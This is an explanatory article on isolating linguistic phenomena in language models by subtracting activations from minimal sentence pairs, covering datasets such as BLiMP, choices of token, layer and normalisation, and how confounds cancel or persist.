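# Minimal-pair activation differences: isolating one linguistic phenomenon inside a language model

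## Minimal pairs and the activations of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. Nobody programs the rules of English into the network, but the text it generates mostly follows them. How the network represents these rules is an open question. One way to study it starts with two sentences, "The dog barks" and "\*The dog bark". Linguists use the asterisk to mark an ungrammatical sentence.

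These two sentences share a topic, a meaning and most of their words, but the second has the wrong verb form for a singular subject. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, ran both members of many such pairs through models and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They reasoned that whatever the two sentences have in common would cancel, leaving the model's representation of the rule. The method needs a good deal of checking, because the remainder could also include other differences between the sentences, such as the difference between the words "barks" and "bark" themselves.

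### Minimal pairs, from sounds to sentences

Minimal pairs come from phonology, the study of sound systems. "Pin" and "bin" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that /p/ and /b/ are separate sound units in English. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used such pairs to work out the sound systems of languages they did not know.

The same logic applies to whole sentences. A linguist changes one thing, asks a speaker whether the sentence is still acceptable, and attributes any change in the answer to the edit. "The dog barks" and "\*The dog bark" form a violation pair, because only one is grammatical. "The dog slept" and "The dogs slept" form an alternation pair, because both are grammatical but differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

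### Grammatical, acceptable, probable, plausible

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language. It is acceptable if speakers find it natural, which depends on habit, memory and context as well as grammar. It is probable if it is likely to occur in real text, and plausible if what it describes could easily happen. Everyday sentences tend to have all four properties, so distinguishing them requires unusual examples.

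Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it describes nothing possible and was very improbable when he wrote it. Paul McCartney's lyric "this ever-changing world in which we live in" has one "in" too many to be grammatical, but people have heard the construction so often that they find it acceptable.

An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. In "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table", the plural "cabinets" sits right next to the verb, and people often make this agreement error. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, say this sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a grammatical one about a cabinet key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Two plausible sentences can also differ in probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in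 *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, compare "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Neither describes anything strange, but the first is far more probable because few people are named Cordelia.

Researchers can measure acceptability directly by asking people, and they can read probabilities from a model, but they have to infer grammaticality. The datasets below therefore use a linguist's rule and a check that ordinary speakers agree with it.

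### BLiMP and its counterparts

Much of the research uses the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), an English dataset by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). It has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 violation pairs that test one narrow contrast. A linguist wrote a template for each paradigm, and a script filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. The paradigms fall into 12 phenomena, four of which appear here.

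| Phenomenon | What the rule requires | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The verb matches its subject in number | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Anaphor agreement | A reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers to | Many girls insulted themselves. | \*Many girls insulted herself. |
| NPI licensing | Words like "ever" need a negative or similar context | The truck has clearly tipped over. | \*The truck has ever tipped over. |
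| Island effects | A question word cannot move out of certain phrases | Which bikes is John fixing? | \*Which is John fixing bikes? |

Testing one rule can require several paradigms. For instance, a determiner and its noun can disagree in number as in "\*that chairs" or as in "\*those chair", and BLiMP tests both.

Warstadt and colleagues checked the labels by having 20 people choose the better sentence in five pairs from each paradigm. The majority choice matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6%. Researchers usually compare models with the individual figure, though Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, suggest that the majority figure may be the more accurate baseline. The templates produce some strange sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), and *Evaluating Neural Language Models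 as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticizes their low structural diversity.

The Chinese and Russian counterparts start from real text. *SLING* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) has 38 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, covering nine phenomena. The team made the pairs mainly by extracting phrases from a parsed Chinese corpus and editing them. An earlier Chinese dataset was built by translating BLiMP's vocabulary, and in some of its pairs both sentences were acceptable. Translation was unlikely to work well because Chinese verbs have no singular and plural forms. SLING instead tests features such as classifiers, the words that stand between a numeral and a noun. The word for "policeman", for example, takes *ming*, not *tiao*. Native speakers picked the right sentence 97.1% of the time.

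Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) built *RuBLiMP* by taking Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books and making them ungrammatical with expert-written rules. The set has 45 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 phenomena. They removed pairs whose grammatical sentence appeared to be in the training data of any of 25 models. Linguistics students judged about 94% of a sample of the pairs to be sound. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a later Chinese set, returns to templates and has 118 paradigms of 300 pairs each.

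Papers on minimal pairs use "phenomenon" in two senses. Zhou and colleagues use it for each of the 67, 38 and 45 paradigms in BLiMP, SLING and RuBLiMP, while Warstadt and colleagues use it for the 12 broad families. The claim that "pairs from the same phenomenon have similar vectors" is much weaker in the first sense, because pairs from one paradigm are all constructed in the same narrow way. From here on, "paradigm" means one of the narrow datasets and "phenomenon" means a family of rules such as subject-verb agreement, whatever words the original paper used.

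### The probability test and its limits

Researchers built these datasets for a test that never looks inside the model. The model reads each sentence of a pair separately, and the researcher adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to successive words:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

A model passes a pair if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. In Warstadt and colleagues' original tests, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, passed 81.5% of the pairs in BLiMP. It scored 99.6% on anaphor agreement but only 70.6% on island effects. Accuracy varies even more between languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) identifies a single significantly best model for some languages, and the scores of these best models range from 68.1% on Church Slavonic to 99.6% on Faroese.

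Hu and colleagues give a formal argument for comparing sentences in pairs. In their model, a writer has a message m to convey and, with a small probability ε, makes a grammatical slip while putting it into words. If P(m) is the probability of the message and K is the number of different slips the writer could make, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and the version with one particular slip has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, which depends only on the errors and not on the message.

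Without the pairing, the message can outweigh the grammar. GPT-2 gave a higher surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, to "The moons emerge" than to "\*The moon emerge", because messages about several moons are rare. Hu and colleagues found the same effect across many sentences with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences and scored each one alone, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Critics of the test, including Evelina Leivada and colleagues, consider this a failure, since people can judge a sentence without seeing the other member of its pair. Hu and colleagues reply that this result is expected if probability reflects messages as well as grammar.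 Their reply answers the objection to pairs, but in making it they also concede that probability alone is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is grammatical.

Even a perfect score would not show how a network reaches its answers. It might give "barks" a high probability after "dog" because the two words often occur together in its training text. Or it might detect that the subject is singular and use that to choose the verb form, as it would for any subject and verb. Either method would get this pair right. Simple word counts cannot explain all of the results, because a model built only from counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2% on BLiMP. Yet GPT-2 did 22 points worse on subject-verb agreement when a noun of the opposite grammatical number stood between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". Warstadt and colleagues warn against reading a high score as proof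 of human-like knowledge.

The information in a model's activations can also differ from what its test behaviour shows. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that how well such probes recovered syntax did not predict how well models did on BLiMP. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to tell normal sentences from scrambled ones, and its scores correlated only weakly with the model's own probabilities. The probe was better than those probabilities at spotting ungrammatical sentences and worse at spotting implausible ones. So the activations appear to hold information about grammar that a sentence's probability does not show. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, argue for examining the activations directly, since word frequency, sentence length, plausibility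 and world knowledge all affect a sentence's probability.

### Activations as vectors

Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Warstadt and colleagues tested has 36. Each layer computes an update from the token's own vector and those of other tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Here, an activation is one token's vector at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

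In models that process text from left to right, as most current ones do, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activations for "The" and "dog" are therefore the same in both sentences of the opening example at every layer, so their difference is zero. The activations first differ at the verb. They can also differ at later tokens, such as the full stop, because the layers carry information forward from the verb.

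Three operations on vectors come up again and again. The dot product of two vectors u and v multiplies their matching entries and adds the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The dot product u · v scales with the length of each vector, where the length |u| is the square root of u · u. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing by both lengths, (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of u onto v, (u · v) / |v|, divides only by the length of v and measures how far u extends in the direction of v.

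If u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), their dot product is 6 and their lengths are 5 and 2, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 and the projection of u onto v is 3. Doubling v would double the dot product without changing the cosine similarity or the projection. Cosine similarity is useful for checking whether two pairs yield the same kind of difference, and projection for measuring how strongly one sentence's activation shows a given difference. When vectors have thousands of entries, even a modest cosine similarity can be meaningful. Two vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Real activations are less evenly spread, so a fair comparison needs a baseline from the model itself.

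### Earlier uses of vector differences

The idea that subtraction can isolate a property is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues presented Word2Vec, a small network that learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it. As Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector closest to "queen". The vectors also captured grammar, since the difference between "walk" and "walked" was parallel to the difference between "swim" and "swam". But each word had the same vector in every sentence, so no subtraction could show whether a verb agreed with its subject. Modern models compute a new vector for each token in its context, so researchers can compare whole sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted the average activation for false statements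 from the average for true ones and used the resulting direction to classify new statements. Other researchers have since used the same technique to look for plausibility and political orientation. Zhou and colleagues applied the subtraction to minimal pairs, using 104 models and 150,000 pairs from BLiMP, SLING and RuBLiMP.

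## How a difference vector is computed

Computing a difference vector takes two runs of the model per pair and no training. It is harder to choose which pairs to use and which of the model's activations to subtract, because these choices determine what the vector can contain.

### The procedure

1. Choose N minimal pairs that test the same contrast.
2. Run the model on the two sentences of each pair separately, with no prompt around them.
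3. Record one activation from each run, at the same layer and at corresponding tokens. Call these z(grammatical) and z(ungrammatical).
4. Subtract one from the other to get the difference vector: Δz = z(grammatical) − z(ungrammatical).
5. If pairs with large differences should not count for more than the rest, rescale each Δz to the same length.
6. Average over the pairs to get the mean difference vector: mean Δz = (Δz₁ + Δz₂ + … + Δz_N) / N.

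Zhou and colleagues stopped at step 4 and compared the individual difference vectors by cosine similarity. The differences for all 67,000 BLiMP pairs at five layers of Llama-2-7B took up only 1.3 GB. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) continued to step 6. They averaged the differences from one part of a BLiMP paradigm, then scored each sentence from the rest by the dot product of its activations with the mean. If the mean captures the contrast, grammatical sentences should score higher than ungrammatical ones.

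The differences can be averaged or combined in other ways, such as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean recovers that vector, but principal component analysis finds no direction because identical vectors do not vary. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version of this analysis that first flips the sign of each difference at random, which would spread identical differences out along their common line.

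### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had three entries instead of thousands, and took these invented values at the full stop.

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The dog barks. | (5, 2, 1) |
| \*The dog bark. | (4, 0, 1) |
| The child sings. | (−1, 4, 3) |
| \*The child sing. | (−3, 3, 3) |

The two difference vectors are:

Δz₁ = (5, 2, 1) − (4, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 0)

Δz₂ = (−1, 4, 3) − (−3, 3, 3) = (2, 1, 0)

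The mean of the two difference vectors is (1.5, 1.5, 0). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The activations of the two grammatical sentences have a cosine similarity of only about 0.21. The difference vectors are more alike because subtraction cancels the third entry, which differs between the dog pair and the child pair but not within either pair.

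### Violation pairs and alternation pairs

A violation pair such as "The dog barks" and "\*The dog bark" can show how a model's activations change when a sentence breaks a rule. In an alternation pair such as "The dog slept" and "The dogs slept", both sentences are grammatical, so the pair can only show how the model encodes a feature, in this case number, and the researcher has to choose the order of subtraction, for instance plural minus singular.

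The two kinds of pair can give different results for the same model. A model might encode the number of every noun without ever comparing it with the verb's number. The alternation pairs would then yield a clear number vector, while the violation pairs would yield nothing specific to the error. A response to the error can appear only if the model combines information from the subject and the verb.

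Both kinds of pair change something besides the target phenomenon. The violation pair replaces a singular verb form with a plural one, so its vector can encode verb number as well as the error. The alternation pair changes the meaning from one dog sleeping to several.

Researchers outside the study of grammaticality mostly use alternation pairs. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) computed difference vectors from regular noun and verb inflections in models that process recorded speech. The differences carried over from one word to another better than chance at every layer, often even from a noun to a verb. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) paired a pleased message with an annoyed one on the same topic, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Their pairs are much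 less closely matched than BLiMP's, but they computed the differences the same way and tested several of the choices below.

### Which token to read

The difference is zero at every position before the first edited token. From that token on, its contents depend on the position. For example, if a BLiMP pair differs only in its last word and each word is one token, the difference is zero at every position before that word.

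| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Nothing: exactly zero |
| girls | girls | Nothing: exactly zero |
| insulted | insulted | Nothing: exactly zero |
| themselves | herself | Mostly the difference between the two words, plus any response to the mismatch with "girls" |
| . | . | Only what the layers carried forward from the pronoun |

At the edited word, the model starts from different vectors for "themselves" and "herself". This initial difference stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. At the full stop, the model starts from the same vector in both sentences, and a difference can arise only when a layer brings in information from the pronoun. That information may be about the error or only about which pronoun came before, so computing the difference at a shared token reduces the influence of word identity but doesn't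 remove it.

Published studies have made very different choices, and the table shows what each rule would pick out in the pair above. *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tracked difference vectors during training and averaged the activations of all tokens in each sentence. Wang and colleagues trained a probe instead of subtracting, but faced the same choice.

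| Study | Token | In "Many girls insulted themselves/herself." | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Last but two | The pronoun if an end marker follows the full stop, otherwise "insulted" | Five, evenly spaced |
| Duan and colleagues | Average of all tokens | A blend of the pronoun and the full stop | Every layer |
| Li and Kim | Pre-critical, critical and final regions, separately | "insulted", the pronoun and the full stop | Last |
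| Muckatira and colleagues | Last content token | The pronoun | Last, for the main results |
| Wang and colleagues | Last token | The full stop | Chosen on separate data |

Zhou and colleagues wanted a late token, so that the model would already have processed the rest of the sentence. They assumed that the text ended with an end-of-sentence marker, which not every tokenizer adds. In this pair, the third-to-last token is the edited pronoun if the marker is present, but "insulted" if it is missing. The difference at "insulted" is zero, so cosine similarity is undefined there.

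They report a cosine similarity above 0.6 between the pair "Anne hasn't respected herself/\*itself" and the pair "Dana hasn't respected herself/\*itself". The activations must come from the pronoun or later, because the sentences in each pair are identical before the pronoun and their difference there would be zero. If the activations come from the pronoun, both vectors contain the difference between "herself" and "itself", and they would probably be similar even in a model that hadn't learned the rule.

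### Pre-critical, critical and final regions

Li and Kim chose their positions based on where the error becomes certain. The critical region is the word or words at which the ungrammatical sentence can no longer be continued grammatically. If this region contains several tokens, Li and Kim average over them. The pre-critical region is the token just before the critical region, and the final region is the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Every sentence has a final region, but only 40 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms have annotations for the critical region.

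The edited word and the critical word are not always the same. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish two layouts:

- In "The cat eats mice" and "\*The cat eat mice", the sentences share their beginning and differ at the critical word.
- In "The cat eats mice" and "\*The cats eats mice", the edit comes earlier and the sentences share the critical word "eats".

The second layout is better for studying the response to an error, because the difference at "eats" cannot come from the verb itself. That difference can still include the subject's number, carried forward from "cat" or "cats".

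The position of the edit also affects whether the pre-critical region is useful as a control. Li and Kim use it as one because neither sentence contains an error at that point, so a probe for grammaticality should fail there. If the edit falls on the critical word, the two activations just before it are identical, and the probe has to fail in any model. The control tests the probe only when the edit comes earlier, as with "cat" and "cats", because the activations then differ. A probe that succeeded there would be detecting something other than an error.

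A fixed rule for choosing the token position can also select different kinds of token in different paradigms. Muckatira and colleagues use the last content token, which is the edited word in "Raymond is selling this sketch/\*sketches" but a shared word in "The students/\*student perform". In BLiMP's island pairs, the last content tokens are different parts of speech. Subtracting at the last word of "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "\*Which is John fixing bikes?" would compare the verb "fixing" with the noun "bikes". The only token shared at the end of both sentences is the question mark.

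The two sentences in a pair can also differ in length, because BLiMP counts both "visit" and "drop by" as single vocabulary items. A tokenizer may also split one form of a word into more pieces than another. Counting from the end of the sentence keeps the final tokens aligned, but the full stop still comes later in one sentence than in the other, and the difference vector may encode this difference in position.

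### One token or an average

Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose a position. In the example above, the three tokens before the edit contribute nothing to the difference, so an unnormalised average is the pronoun's difference plus the full stop's, divided by five. Dividing by five does not affect cosine similarity, but the result includes the pronoun's difference and all the information about word identity in it. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may miss token-level detail.

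Said and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how reproducible the resulting vector was. They split their topics into two groups at random, computed a mean difference vector from each, and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They call the average over 100 such splits split-half agreement. For English and Hausa, the final token gave higher split-half agreement than the average of all tokens in all four models they tested. For Yoruba the results were mixed. In the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested, split-half agreement was 0.101 with the final token and 0.317 with the average. These results are for sentiment, which can be spread over a whole message, so they may not carry over to grammatical agreement errors, which are usually tied to one or two words.

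Software usually processes sentences in batches and lengthens the shorter ones with padding tokens. The last position may therefore be padding, so the researcher has to find the last real token of each sentence.

### Which layer to read

Before the first layer, the difference at a shared token such as the full stop is zero if the token has the same position in both sentences. The model needs at least one layer to bring information from the edited word to that token, and usually more to combine that word with its subject. The model uses the last layer's activation to predict the next token, so a difference there may partly reflect which words are likely to follow.

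The best layer also seems to vary with the rule. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the vectors were most distinctive in lower layers for ellipsis, middle layers for argument structure and upper layers for determiner-noun agreement. Reading only one layer could therefore make one phenomenon look better represented than another simply because of the layer chosen. Li and Kim, who used only the last layer, note that the choice of layer can substantially affect their probes' accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best.

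When researchers try dozens of layers and report the best one, that layer may do well by luck. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer on separate data. Said and colleagues did the same, selecting on ten topics and measuring on fifteen others. Said and colleagues also found that the layer with the most reproducible vector can be the wrong choice. For the model AfroLlama on averaged Yoruba text, that was layer 2, with a split-half agreement of 0.943. But the vector there was reliably measuring sentence length, since it had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They therefore excluded any layer where this similarity reached 0.15.

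### Normalising and centring

Rescaling can happen at three points, with different effects. Said and colleagues rescaled the mean difference vector to length 1, which leaves its direction unchanged. Rescaling each difference before averaging, as in step 5, can change the mean's direction, because pairs with large differences no longer have more weight. Duan and colleagues rescaled each sentence's vector before subtracting, which can change the difference itself. For example, (6, 8) minus (3, 4) is (3, 4), but rescaling both vectors to length 1 makes each (0.6, 0.8), so their difference is zero. This helps if variation in length is irrelevant, but it loses information if the model encodes something in length.

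A few entries of the activations can also have far larger means and variances than the others, so a cosine similarity computed from these vectors may depend almost entirely on those few entries. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, divides every entry by its standard deviation for this reason. The same step would work for difference vectors.

Centring means subtracting an average activation. If the average is the same for both sentences, this has no effect on a difference vector:

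(z(grammatical) − m) − (z(ungrammatical) − m) = Δz

Li and Kim instead subtract a separate average for each token, computed from all the activations they collected for that token. At a full stop, the average is again the same for both sentences and cancels. At an edited verb it does not:

(z(grammatical) − m(barks)) − (z(ungrammatical) − m(bark)) = Δz − (m(barks) − m(bark))

Centring removes the average difference between the two words, which is the main unwanted part of the vector at that position. It works only if each word appears in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so "bark" would also have to appear in a sentence like "The dogs bark". If "barks" were always correct in the data and "bark" always wrong, the difference between their averages would include the model's response to the error, and centring would remove that too.

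### What the pairing adds

The mean difference vector has a second description. Rearranging the sum in step 6 gives:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ(grammatical) − zᵢ(ungrammatical)) = (1/N) Σ zᵢ(grammatical) − (1/N) Σ zᵢ(ungrammatical)

The right-hand side is the average activation of the grammatical sentences minus the average of the ungrammatical ones. The two sides are equal whenever the pairs have equal weight, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) also notes. In the worked example, the averages are (2, 3, 2) and (0.5, 1.5, 2), and their difference is again (1.5, 1.5, 0).

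A mass-mean probe uses this difference of averages as its direction, so it is the same as a mean difference vector if both use the same activations and count every sentence once. The two can differ if a sentence belongs to several pairs, if the researcher rescales each difference, or if some sentences lack their partner. Li and Kim usually fit a probe to 1,600 sentences drawn at random, often from a set of 2,000. If a draw from 2,000 ignores the pairing, it will contain on average about 640 complete pairs and about 320 sentences without their partner.

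The mean difference therefore doesn't depend on which grammatical sentence is paired with which ungrammatical one. For example, we can swap the partners in the worked example. Subtracting "\*The child sing" from "The dog barks" gives (8, −1, −2), and subtracting "\*The dog bark" from "The child sings" gives (−5, 4, 2). The mean is still (1.5, 1.5, 0).

Pairing matters earlier, when the researcher collects the sentences. Each grammatical sentence has an ungrammatical counterpart, so both classes cover the same topics in the same proportions. With unrelated sentences, the grammatical class might happen to have more sentences about dogs, and the difference of averages would partly reflect that topic.

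Matching also makes the estimate less noisy. Take one entry of the activation, and suppose it has variance s² in each class and a correlation of r between the two members of a pair. The variance of the mean difference over N pairs is then:

2s²(1 − r) / N

For unrelated sentences, r is zero. If r is 0.9, the variance is ten times smaller, so 100 minimal pairs give as precise an estimate as 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences collected separately. Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two members of a pair were also correlated, and that the correlation generally weakened as the members became less alike.

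Pairing also makes it possible to check whether the individual differences point in similar directions. The mean alone cannot show this, because scattered differences can have the same mean as similar ones. In the worked example, the two difference vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct partners and about −0.86 with the partners swapped, although the mean is the same.

Zhou and colleagues measure this agreement by comparing the difference vectors with one another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which studies vectors added to activations to change a model's output, instead compares each pair's difference with the mean difference. In the worked example, each difference has a similarity of about 0.95 with the mean, higher than the 0.8 between the two differences. This is partly because each difference contributes half of the mean,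 an effect that becomes negligible with many pairs.

Muckatira and colleagues measure how many directions the differences spread over. They subtract the mean from every difference vector, stack the results into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then:

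effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 10 if it is spread equally over ten directions. The calculation subtracts the mean first, so it measures how the pairs vary around their average, not how large that average is.

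## Why subtraction should cancel topic and meaning, and what that assumes

Zhou and colleagues justify difference vectors by arguing that whatever the two sentences share will cancel. In one place they conclude that the difference "only contains information about that phenomenon", but in their formal definition they write more cautiously that it "primarily captures" the phenomenon. They also acknowledge that some pairs in existing datasets may differ in more than the intended way. Which wording is right depends on how a model combines the information it represents about a sentence.

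### What subtraction and averaging remove

Suppose that an activation is the sum of five parts:

activation = shared content + phenomenon + edited word + interaction + noise

Shared content covers everything the two sentences have in common, such as the topic and the unedited words. The phenomenon term depends only on whether the sentence obeys the rule. The edited-word term is what "barks" or "bark" would contribute in any sentence. The interaction term covers any way the effect of the error depends on the rest of the sentence, for instance if a model represented agreement errors differently in sentences about animals. Noise is whatever is left, which consists of the quirks of individual sentences. It does not vary from run to run, because a model computes practically the same activation every time it processes the same sentence.

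| Part | In one difference vector | In the mean over many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content | Cancels | Absent |
| Phenomenon | Stays | Stays |
| Edited word | Stays | Shrinks only if no word is wrong more often than right |
| Interaction | Stays | The part peculiar to each context shrinks, and any average effect stays |
| Noise | Stays, and is usually larger than in one sentence | Shrinks |

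Subtraction removes what the two sentences share, and averaging removes what varies from pair to pair. Neither removes what always accompanies the error.

Averaging reduces noise slowly. If the noise is independent across pairs, averaging 100 pairs reduces its typical size to a tenth, and averaging the 1,000 pairs of a BLiMP paradigm reduces it to about a thirtieth. But if every grammatical sentence contained "herself" and every ungrammatical one "itself", the difference between those two pronouns would be as large after 1,000 pairs as after one. The same is true of less visible differences that accompany the error, such as the low probability of the ungrammatical word, and these need their own controls.

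### Subject-verb agreement in four sentences

Subject-verb agreement shows how to remove the edited word. Let S be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let V be +1 for a singular verb form ("barks") and −1 for a plural one ("bark"). The product SV is then +1 when subject and verb agree and −1 when they do not. Write the activation as

h = m + sS + vV + gSV

The capital letters are scalars and the lowercase letters are vectors. The vector m represents the content that all four sentences share, s the subject's grammatical number, v the verb form, and g subject-verb agreement.

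| Sentence | S | V | SV | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | +1 | +1 | +1 | m + s + v + g |
| \*The dog bark | +1 | −1 | −1 | m + s − v − g |
| The dogs bark | −1 | −1 | +1 | m − s − v + g |
| \*The dogs barks | −1 | +1 | −1 | m − s + v − g |

Subtracting within each pair gives:

"The dog barks" − "\*The dog bark" = 2v + 2g

"The dogs bark" − "\*The dogs barks" = −2v + 2g

Subtraction removes the shared content and the subject's number from both differences, but each still contains the verb ending, v. The correct verb has the "-s" in the first pair but not in the second, so v appears with opposite signs. Averaging the two differences cancels v and leaves only the agreement term, 2g.

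If the researcher uses only one kind of pair, the verb ending can dominate the measured difference. Suppose the verb-ending vector v is at right angles to g, the vector the researcher wants, and three times as long. The difference from a singular pair then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with g. Other singular pairs would give almost the same difference, so the researcher could mistake their similarity for evidence of a consistent agreement vector. The differences from singular and plural pairs would have a cosine similarity of −0.8, even though both kinds of pair test the same rule.

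Each verb form should be right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half. The balance has to be close. If 60% of the pairs have singular subjects, the mean is 2g + 0.4v, and with v three times as long as g, the leftover verb-ending term is more than half as long as the agreement term. When a dataset is uneven, the researcher can average the singular and plural pairs separately and then average the two results.

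The same arithmetic works if the researcher edits the subject instead. "The dog barks" minus "\*The dogs barks" is 2s + 2g, and "The dogs bark" minus "\*The dog bark" is −2s + 2g. The average is again 2g.

Not every rule allows this kind of balance. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Even Sonia had often hidden" and "\*Even Sonia had ever hidden". There is no context that makes "ever" right and "often" wrong in the same way. After "Only Sonia had", both words are fine. But this still gives the researcher what is needed, because the "only" pair shows the difference between the two words without any error:

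("Even … often" − "Even … ever") − ("Only … often" − "Only … ever")

The word difference cancels, leaving the response to the misplaced "ever" and any other effect that "ever" has after "even" but not after "only". The same calculation for agreement, with "barks" minus "bark" in both brackets, gives 4g.

For any one set of four sentences, the formula for h holds however the model behaves, because four activations always determine m, s, v and g exactly. The researcher makes assumptions by treating g as the same vector for other nouns and verbs, and by interpreting it as agreement.

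### One change and one message

The argument assumes that the edit changes only one property, which is not true of all published pairs. One BLiMP pair that Zhou and colleagues discuss contrasts "These children were stunned" with "\*These children were come here", which changes the verb and also adds a word. Less closely matched pairs can differ in more ways. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build difference vectors for changing a model's output. They warn that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, wording and format as well as in the intended concept, so a vector can encode one of these differences instead. Their program writes prompts automatically and discards any pair whose lists of clue words differ in length by more than two tokens. Only about a quarter of the pairs pass this and their other filters.

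A pair can also differ by a single word and still mean two different things. The model that Hu and colleagues use to defend paired comparisons gives this problem a precise form. Let G be 1 if a writer puts the message into words correctly and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of a sentence is then a sum over every message it could come from, with and without an error:

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | message, G) × P(G | message) × P(message)

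The model gives every message exactly one correct wording, so a grammatical sentence has one message of its own. An ungrammatical sentence has none, and its likely messages are those of the grammatical sentences close to it. With ε (the chance of an error) and K (the number of possible errors) as before, its probability is approximately:

P(ungrammatical sentence) = (ε/K) × total probability of all messages one error away

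The earlier result that the message cancels within a pair therefore holds only if the probability of nearby messages, relative to the intended one, is roughly the same across pairs. "\*The moon emerge" shows how this can fail, because it is one edit away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". We can pair it with either sentence, and the number of errors is the same. Suppose that a message about one moon is nine times as probable as a message about several, and that no other message is close. Then "The moon emerges" is 0.9K/ε times as probable as "\*The moon emerge", but "The moons emerge" is only 0.1K/ε times as probable.

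Hu and colleagues therefore include the message in their definition of a minimal pair. The ungrammatical sentence must be a very likely attempt to express its partner's message, with exactly one thing wrong. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "\*He went to the store herself" fail this test, because the writer of the second sentence probably meant to describe a man, or some woman other than Cordelia. Even pairs in linguistics journals can differ widely. Hu and colleagues found one that matches a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". To avoid such cases, they dropped the quarter of the pairs that needed the most edits to turn one sentence into the other.

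Hu and colleagues' model also predicts that when two sentences share a message, the difference in their log probabilities correlates with the difference in how acceptable people find them, because both differences depend on the error. They found this correlation in English and Chinese. The model further predicts a weaker correlation for less closely matched pairs, which they found in English but not clearly in Chinese.

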